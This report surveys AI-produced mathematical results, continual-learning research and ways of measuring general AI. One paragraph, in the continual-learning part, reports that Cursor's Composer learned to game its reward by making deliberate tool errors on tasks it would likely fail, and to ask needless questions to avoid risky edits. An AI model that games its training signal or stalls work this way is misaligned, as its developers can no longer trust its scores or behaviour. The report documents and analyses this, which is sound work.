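In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Will Sawin, trace where the proof's ideas came from. They explain that one can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. It is then natural to try other number systems, called number fields. Each has a degree, roughly the number of independent directions in it. The obvious approach is to choose one number field and use more and more of its points. Sawin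 shows that this gives exactly Erdős's old result whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help.

The AI instead kept the size of the points fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit. Alon and colleagues identify this as a novel ingredient. Most of the other parts of the proof already existed. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s how to build the infinite towers of number fields it needs, and an important counting step resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

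In Boden's terms, the proof is mostly combinational, since it applies advanced number theory to a question about points and distances. It is also exploratory, because it generalizes Erdős's construction. The case for calling it transformational is weak. Letting the degree grow arguably changed the rules, and Arul Shankar writes that the proof alters the earlier paradigm "quite a bit", but he adds that exchanging what is fixed for what varies is familiar in parts of number theory. Shankar nonetheless concludes that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas, and the evidence supports him.

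Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the AI's proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. He suspects that these hints are short compared with those needed for the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which introduced several unexpected tools to the subject. On this account, the AI did well partly because it knew so much mathematics and could spend effort on an idea that was unlikely to work. Gowers did not expect AI to remain limited to proofs of this kind.

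Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine could have found a counterexample with about the same effort they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, because most experts believed Erdős was right. The model's recorded reasoning shows that it spent most of its effort trying to prove him wrong, a surprising choice that turned out to be valuable.

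### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two inputs that are very close together cannot give the same output. The conjecture said that in that case no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are, and that another map of the same kind reverses the first.

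In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map that takes three numbers to three numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the counterexample with a page of algebra, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that more than a thousand coefficients all have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to succeed.

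*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. People supplied the explanation afterwards. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), an infinite family of similar examples came the day after the discovery, and a geometric account came three days after that.

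Tao's version of the explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, *L*₁*L*₂*L*₃. Any of the three could have been the linear expression, so three different inputs give the same output. But a small change to the input cannot swap the factors, so nearby inputs always give different outputs. The remaining step is to find a slice of this larger space that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao checks by calculation that such a slice exists, but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

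Exploratory creativity fits best among Boden's kinds, because the AI found a remarkable map under an unchanged definition of which maps were allowed. This judgment is less secure than the one for unit distances because, as Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture*, the AI didn't explain its answer. If it had used something like Tao's geometry, the work would look more like a combination of ideas.

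### The Riemann hypothesis and other results

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, except for a simple, well-understood set. The positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", which is close to the definition of combinational creativity.

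Alpöge found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

Nobody can yet separate Claude's ideas from Alpöge's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of work in which an expert repeatedly guided the model, and cites one number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). If the proof contains a transformational idea, mathematicians will have to find it in the 17 million lines.

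Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. One can calculate a determinant or a permanent from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fast methods exist for calculating determinants of large grids. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the most important of the year so far in his field.

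The human contribution is clearer for a result on minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest ways to connect all the points of a network, such as houses to a water main. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method researchers had sought for decades, one that always finds such a tree in time proportional to the size of the network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

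Recent records for elliptic curves required much less originality from the AI. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful the solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. No one had found these curves before, and mathematicians value them. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

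### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. A company can solve a problem with a proof that nobody learns from. The statement also argues that treating these problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

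*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Mathew's similar complaint that the Jacobian counterexample can be checked but does not "tell a story". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that understanding a result means being able to regenerate it from its idea. McBurnett reports that after the Riemann proof, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

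One reply is that a proof has value before anyone understands it. Huxiu's *黎曼猜想被证明之后* (2026) points out that many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", a condition mathematicians can now drop. Understanding can also come later, with help from AI. People explained the Jacobian example within days, and Huxiu reports that somebody has already used AI to prepare a 164-page account of the Riemann proof's main argument. Thomas Bloom asks whether the unit distance proof taught mathematicians something about the subject, and answers with a "moderated yes" because it showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected.

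These replies show that the results satisfy Boden's definition, but they do not fully answer the medalists. A proof that introduces a reusable method is more valuable than one that only settles a question, and nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof introduces such a method. The medalists also object to the incentives, since a company that wants headlines has little reason to spend months explaining its results.

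### Finding a question worth asking

People chose all these problems. Daniel Litt observes in the unit distance remarks that the best independent work by AI has come from going through lists of open problems and solving some, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the questions they do ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He added that great conjectures are named after the people who posed them.

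There is a little evidence, however, that AI can find its own questions, at least in the modest sense of noticing that a by-product is worth publishing. Anthropic describes an earlier occasion on which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function and volunteered to write it up. The result raised a proven lower limit on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches.

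Judging which research is worth doing is a related skill, and models are still poor at it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two scored near chance and one below it. Models had become far better at mathematics in the meantime, so this kind of judgment does not seem to come automatically with skill at solving problems. Experts also disagree with one another about proposals, which limits how much any score on this test can mean.

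### Rediscovering a theory

A still harder test would be to produce a new theory. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in the early twentieth century and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory would be new to the model, and researchers could check the answer.

Easier versions have a long history. Around 1980 Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote BACON, a program that looked for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. Given the distance *D* of each orbiting body and the time *P* it takes to go round, it found that *D*³/*P*² is always the same, which is Kepler's third law. Mars, for example, is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to go round, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54. But the researchers had chosen the two quantities that mattered,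 and choosing them was a large part of Kepler's achievement.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on simulated orbits without specifying what to look for. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had learned to continue orbits without finding the simple rule behind them. Unlike current reasoning models, though, this small specialized network could not propose a law and test it with a program.

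Those models cannot be tested fairly, because their training data includes the work of Newton and Einstein. A fair test would require a new model trained only on text from before the discovery in question. If that model failed, it might lack creativity, or it might have had too little training data, since far less text survives from before 1915 than today's models are trained on.

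## Learning from experience and remembering it

Suppose a small accounting firm hires a trainee on the same day it starts using a language model, and both spend six months on the same kinds of work. In the first week, the trainee sends a client's accounts to the wrong partner and spends an hour working out how one supplier numbers its invoices. By the sixth month, she no longer has either problem. She also does work nobody would have given her at the start, because she knows the clients and can tell which odd figures matter.

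The model may have been better than the trainee on the first day, but its developer fixed its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, before the firm began using it. If every conversation starts with no record of earlier ones, the model will still be sending the accounts to the wrong partner in the sixth month. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) describes a model that has just finished a task as "no better at the next similar task than it was before".

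This comparison is unfair because the trainee has a notebook and a filing cabinet and the model does not. A fixed model with good records might improve too. How much is a central question in research on continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience after the original training.

### Context, notes and weights

People use the word "learning" for three different things. A model can use what is in its context, which is the text it can read at that moment. It can write notes to a file and read them back later. Or further training can change its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes lasting changes of either kind with one equation:

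(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here θ is the weights, *s* is everything the harness keeps outside them, *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns *e* into a change in θ or *s*. Writing a note changes *s* but not θ. A conversation that the harness deletes changes neither.

A model can learn from context immediately, without any training. If the manager writes "Harbour Foods goes to Priya", the model can follow that instruction for the rest of the conversation. The network stores intermediate results for every token it has read and uses them as it writes each new one. The memory this takes grows in proportion to the text. If a model needed 100 kilobytes per token, 200,000 tokens would take up 20 gigabytes and a million would take up 100. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that the stored results can grow to take up more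 memory than the model's weights.

Developers therefore limit the context. Composer 2.5, a model made for the programming tool Cursor, accepts up to 200,000 tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If the accounting firm produces 10,000 words of emails and documents per working day, it will produce about 1.25 million words in six months, or roughly 1.7 million tokens, which is more than eight times Composer's limit. Some models accept more, but the firm's records would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

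When the context is full, the harness can compact it into a summary, but every summary leaves something out. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Good summaries keep important details more reliably than that, but nobody knows at the time of writing which details will matter months later.

Notes last longer than a conversation and, unlike weights, can be read, corrected or deleted by a person. But the model has to select what is worth writing down and find it again when it matters. GPT-6 did much worse at ARC-AGI-3's games with only its own notes than when the harness also kept its reasoning. Notes also go out of date, and some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to tell from an email that a client is about to leave.

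### How much models gain from their records

To measure learning, researchers have to separate it from the ability a system already had. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its history and once without. They calculate

gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

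In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and the database records prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context, compared with 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 20.1% and 7.8%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones. That is practically the same as its gain with plain context, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats systems designed to manage memory is too strong for at least this one. Agents often held on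 to early mistaken beliefs even when the feedback contradicted them. All these models are now some way behind the best.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on longer work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents kept notes and reusable skills, but their weights stayed fixed. The best, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. These figures reflect ability as well as learning, since an agent that lacks the skill for the second assignment never reaches the third, however well it remembers the first.

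### Changing the weights

Training a model on its experience stores that experience in the weights, so it takes up no space in the context. Training can also build skills that nobody could write down. But new training can cause catastrophic forgetting, as it does in game-playing networks. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) adds that updates to a deployed model never stop, so even slight damage from each one will eventually wear away its general abilities.

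One precaution against forgetting is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. A large grid of weights, *W*, becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin grids whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 262,000, which is 1.6% of that number. Deleting the adapter restores the original model. But while the adapter is in use, it can change the model's behavior on every task, so forgetting is still possible.

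Other methods restrict which weights can change. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* tests one such method on models with a built-in table of memories for short sequences of tokens. Training changes only the table rows that the current task uses, and the rest of the network stays fixed. In nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, parts of a network change at different speeds, so that fast parts can learn new information while slow parts keep older knowledge.

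*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. The study measures forgetting by backward transfer:

backward transfer = average of (*R*ₖ,ⱼ − *R*ⱼ,ⱼ)

Backward transfer is the average of *R*ₖ,ⱼ − *R*ⱼ,ⱼ over every task but the last, where *R*ₖ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task *j* after the model has learned all *k* tasks and *R*ⱼ,ⱼ is the accuracy right after it learned task *j*. Suppose a model learns an invoice task, then a payroll task, then a third task. If by the end its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60% on invoices and from 70% to 66% on payroll, its backward transfer is −12 percentage points, the average of −20 and −4.

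GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, caused the most forgetting. It raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the instructions had adapted to biology. A firm could avoid this by keeping separate instructions for each job. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its earlier version, was the most stable method. It was the only one that finished with all three scores at least as high as before training.

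However, a method that protects old knowledge will also protect old knowledge that has become false. The trainee, for example, has to forget last year's tax rate without forgetting how to calculate tax. The same study used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether models could learn facts that had changed. Self-distillation struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did better, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

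### Context and weights compared directly

The best direct comparison comes from Apple and the University of California, San Diego. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion weights a stream of related tasks in each of four settings: fixing bugs in one software project, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one financial database. The model attempted each task in rounds of 16. The researchers scored only the first round, before the model could learn from that task, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

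Some versions kept records of successful attempts in the context until it was full. Others updated an adapter, either by reinforcement learning or by self-distillation. In this form of self-distillation, a copy of the model receives a successful attempt or the feedback, and training moves the model's outputs towards the copy's. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five orderings of the tasks.

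| Method | Software | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

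Context was clearly better than either kind of training alone. Adding reinforcement learning to context gained only another 2.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between orderings, but it raised the average under all four ways of choosing what to keep. When the context also included failed attempts, adding reinforcement learning gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 comparisons.

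The records of the model's actions suggest why reinforcement learning and keeping past attempts in context complement each other. With past attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also often stopped checking its work. Reinforcement learning restored some of the checking. In one task, the model had to split an electricity bill and request payment from each roommate. With context alone, it read the requests back in about 6% of attempts and succeeded in 10 of 16. With reinforcement learning as well, it read them back in about 44% and succeeded every time.

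These streams had only 21 to 44 tasks, which favours context because the records had little time to outgrow it. On the longest stream, the database one, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as context. This weakly suggests that context's advantage shrinks as streams get longer, but the settings also differed in many other ways. The model was also small, and larger models may use either method better.

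### How much data people and models need

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, or roughly 100,000 times what the child heard.

The ratio exaggerates the difference. The child also sees, touches things and gets replies, and she starts with a brain shaped by evolution, which Chollet's measure would count as prior knowledge. The model also learns far more law, chemistry and foreign vocabulary than any ten-year-old. After training, it can often pick up a new format from two or three examples in its context. It needs enormous amounts of data mainly when it learns by changing its weights.

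Researchers have used the ARC puzzles to find out how little data a network can learn from. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from random weights on about a thousand puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics processor. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats the grids as pictures and reaches 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, also using only ARC data.

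Both results depend on test-time training, in which the network adjusts its weights to the worked examples in the test puzzles before it answers. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network with 50 million weights scored 9% when answering directly and 47.75% after test-time training. Part of that gain came from generating 128 candidate answers per puzzle and making two guesses instead of one.

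Learning from a single puzzle is much harder. The network that solved 44% of the puzzles solved 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu built to work without earlier training, also solves 20%. ARC Prize reports that the program has only 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

These results show that neural networks can sometimes find a new rule without internet-sized training data, but people had already supplied much of the necessary knowledge. The 44% network's score dropped to 24% when its author removed the part that encodes how cells are arranged in a grid. The author also says that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles. A network that had learned only from ARC could not read an invoice. Scores on easier puzzles also do not carry over well to harder ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance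 on ARC-AGI* found that another small network, HRM, solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 2% of ARC-AGI-2.

Test-time training is also not continual learning unless the system keeps the changes to its weights. One method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* resets the weights after every input, and it did not steadily accumulate skills across the three tasks.

### Learning in models that people already use

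The weights of the leading general-purpose models do not appear to change with each customer's use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so praising an answer in a chat does not change them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise reported no known case of a frontier model learning through its weights in use. Neither page is dated, but *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as learning through stored memories and skills.

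Cursor comes closer with Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

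Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately making such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it asked needless questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor corrected the reward both times.

This is lasting learning from experience, but it differs from the trainee's. Cursor pools the reactions of all its users and gives everyone the same new model. The accounting firm would supply almost none of the billions of tokens used, and the updated model would not have information about Harbour Foods. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations. The kind of reinforcement learning Mirtaheri and colleagues used needs far less data, but it relied on rounds of 16 fresh attempts at each task and an automatic score. The firm can send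 a client only one letter and may never learn why he was unhappy with it.

Companies also have good reasons to be cautious about letting models learn during deployment. Transformer warns that if every user's feedback changed a model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that after six months of deployment, the model would have different weights from the one evaluators tested. Cursor can test each version before release, but that would be harder if thousands of firms each had a model that changed every day.

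### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Some researchers regard continual learning as the main ability that AI still lacks. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that only this gap needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary research will probably close the others. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the definition of general AI that Khoja helped to write. He and Hiscott accept that a long context can imitate memory, but say this is impractical over weeks or months. They expect the solution to be an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models, perhaps involving lasting changes to the weights.

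*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests, as a further reason, that learning from context probably only recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. Nobody has shown where the limit of recombination lies, but it can accomplish a lot, since GPT-6 worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights.

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton also wants agents to learn continuously, because he thinks the world is far too complex for any model to capture in advance. But he expects forgetting to be less of a problem, calling it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an interest in this being true, because he co-founded a company to build such agents.

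The opposing view is that long contexts, notes and frequent retraining will be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this view in August 2025. Khoja and Hiscott quote him as saying that models already learn within their context and that ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" could perhaps supply the rest, including updates to the weights during a conversation. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results support the claim about context.

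There is also evidence that retraining need not destroy old knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers continued training six models on newer web text, and five also became more accurate about events before their original cutoff. The paper notes that earlier research on forgetting mostly assumed that new data would not overlap with the old. New web pages repeat much of what older ones contained, so they probably work like the old examples that engineers mix in to prevent forgetting.

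Retraining of this kind works well for public knowledge, such as a new tax law. It does little for what the trainee learns about her own clients, because the firm would not want that information in a model its competitors also use. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether notes can hold enough private and unwritten knowledge.

A long trial in real offices could decide this. Several firms would use the same model in three forms: one with no memory, one with fixed weights and the best available notes, and one that also updated its weights from the firm's work. New employees would do the same jobs. At the end of each month, the models and the employees would do unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty, some of which depended on the firm's habits or on recently changed rules. Researchers could then use Asawa and colleagues' gain to measure what each had learned, and would test separately for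 lost skills.

If the model with notes kept improving for six months and gained about as much as the employees, this kind of work would not require lasting weight updates. If its gains levelled off after a few weeks while the employees kept improving, notes would not be enough. The version with weight updates would then show whether existing training methods could make up the difference or researchers needed a new one.

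## General AI measured against people, and the claims that it has arrived

Whether a machine matches people depends on which people and which tasks we choose for the comparison. A model that translates Finnish fairly well will beat almost any adult chosen at random, since few adults know any Finnish, but it will lose to most professional translators. Much of the argument about whether general AI has arrived is about which people and tasks to choose.

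Four ways of measuring general AI are prominent in the debate over whether it has arrived. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up scores for ten mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. OpenAI's charter defines general AI by the valuable work it could do.

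| Yardstick | People used as the reference | Tasks that count | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill in question | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | "Emerging" in 2025 |
| Ten-ability score | A well-educated adult | Tests of ten mental abilities | 57% for GPT-5 |
| Cognitive taxonomy | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Private tests of ten faculties | Hypothetical systems only |
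| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Most economically valuable work | No agreed test |

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to define general AI by a series of stages, like those used for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold. They classified systems from 2023 and earlier as follows.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
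| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

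From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a level on most tasks to be given that rating, so a Competent one may still be superhuman at some tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks. Todd reports that the 2025 revision still rated AI as Emerging.

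A model's rating can depend on what "most" means. Suppose testers agree on ten tasks, and a model beats the median skilled adult on seven of them. The model is Competent if "most" means at least seven tasks, but only Emerging if it means at least eight. Morris and colleagues do not set the required share. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also do not specify which tasks belong on the list, and propose that testers keep adding new ones.

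The standard for level 2, Competent, may be harder to meet than it sounds. A typical bookkeeper is worse at translation, programming and contract law than the median professional in each field. If the list of tasks covered many occupations, almost nobody would meet the standard, which would be closer to the combined skills of a workforce than to those of one person.

The scheme also has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a graded scale instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the scale has five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

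### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues base their measure of general AI on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The measure covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
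| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, which includes remembering the gist of a story and continuing to apply a user's corrections over time. Retrieval, a separate ability, includes recalling known facts without inventing any.

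Many of the tests are easy for people. They cover what one educated person can usually do, not the combined expertise of every profession, so a score of 100% would not mean a model could do most jobs. Todd doubts that a perfect score would even be enough for general AI, because some abilities are hard to test.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 in a good harness, especially on memory, but he gave no score. GPT-6's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would also score higher on reasoning, but that isn't enough to calculate a total score.

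Anyone scoring a newer model would have to decide what counts as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses how well different definitions of general AI could settle a dispute. It notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but testers still choose how to weight them, set the conditions for memory and combine the scores. Equal weights, for instance, make speed as important as reasoning. If testers let a model use notes from earlier sessions, its memory storage score could rise well above zero without any change to its parameters.

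### Averages that hide a zero

Suppose one system scores 90% on all ten abilities, and another scores 100% on nine and 0% on memory storage. Both average 90%, but the second would forget every client it met.

A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, avoids this. The balanced system still gets 90%, but the forgetful one gets zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also both get zero, which would hide all the progress between them.

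Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He uses a family of averages,

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

where each *s* is the score for one ability and *p* determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati calculates the result for values of *p* from −1 to 1, draws a curve through them, and takes the curve's average height as the final score.

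| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero only because he replaces scores of zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a number a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 4%, so the 16% depends on an arbitrary choice.

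The measure is very sensitive to the weakest ability. Fourati raises GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rises by only three points, to 61%, but the average height of the curve under his formula rises from 24% to about 55%. If testers let a model use notes and therefore gave it 30% for memory, that decision alone would raise its score by more than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did.

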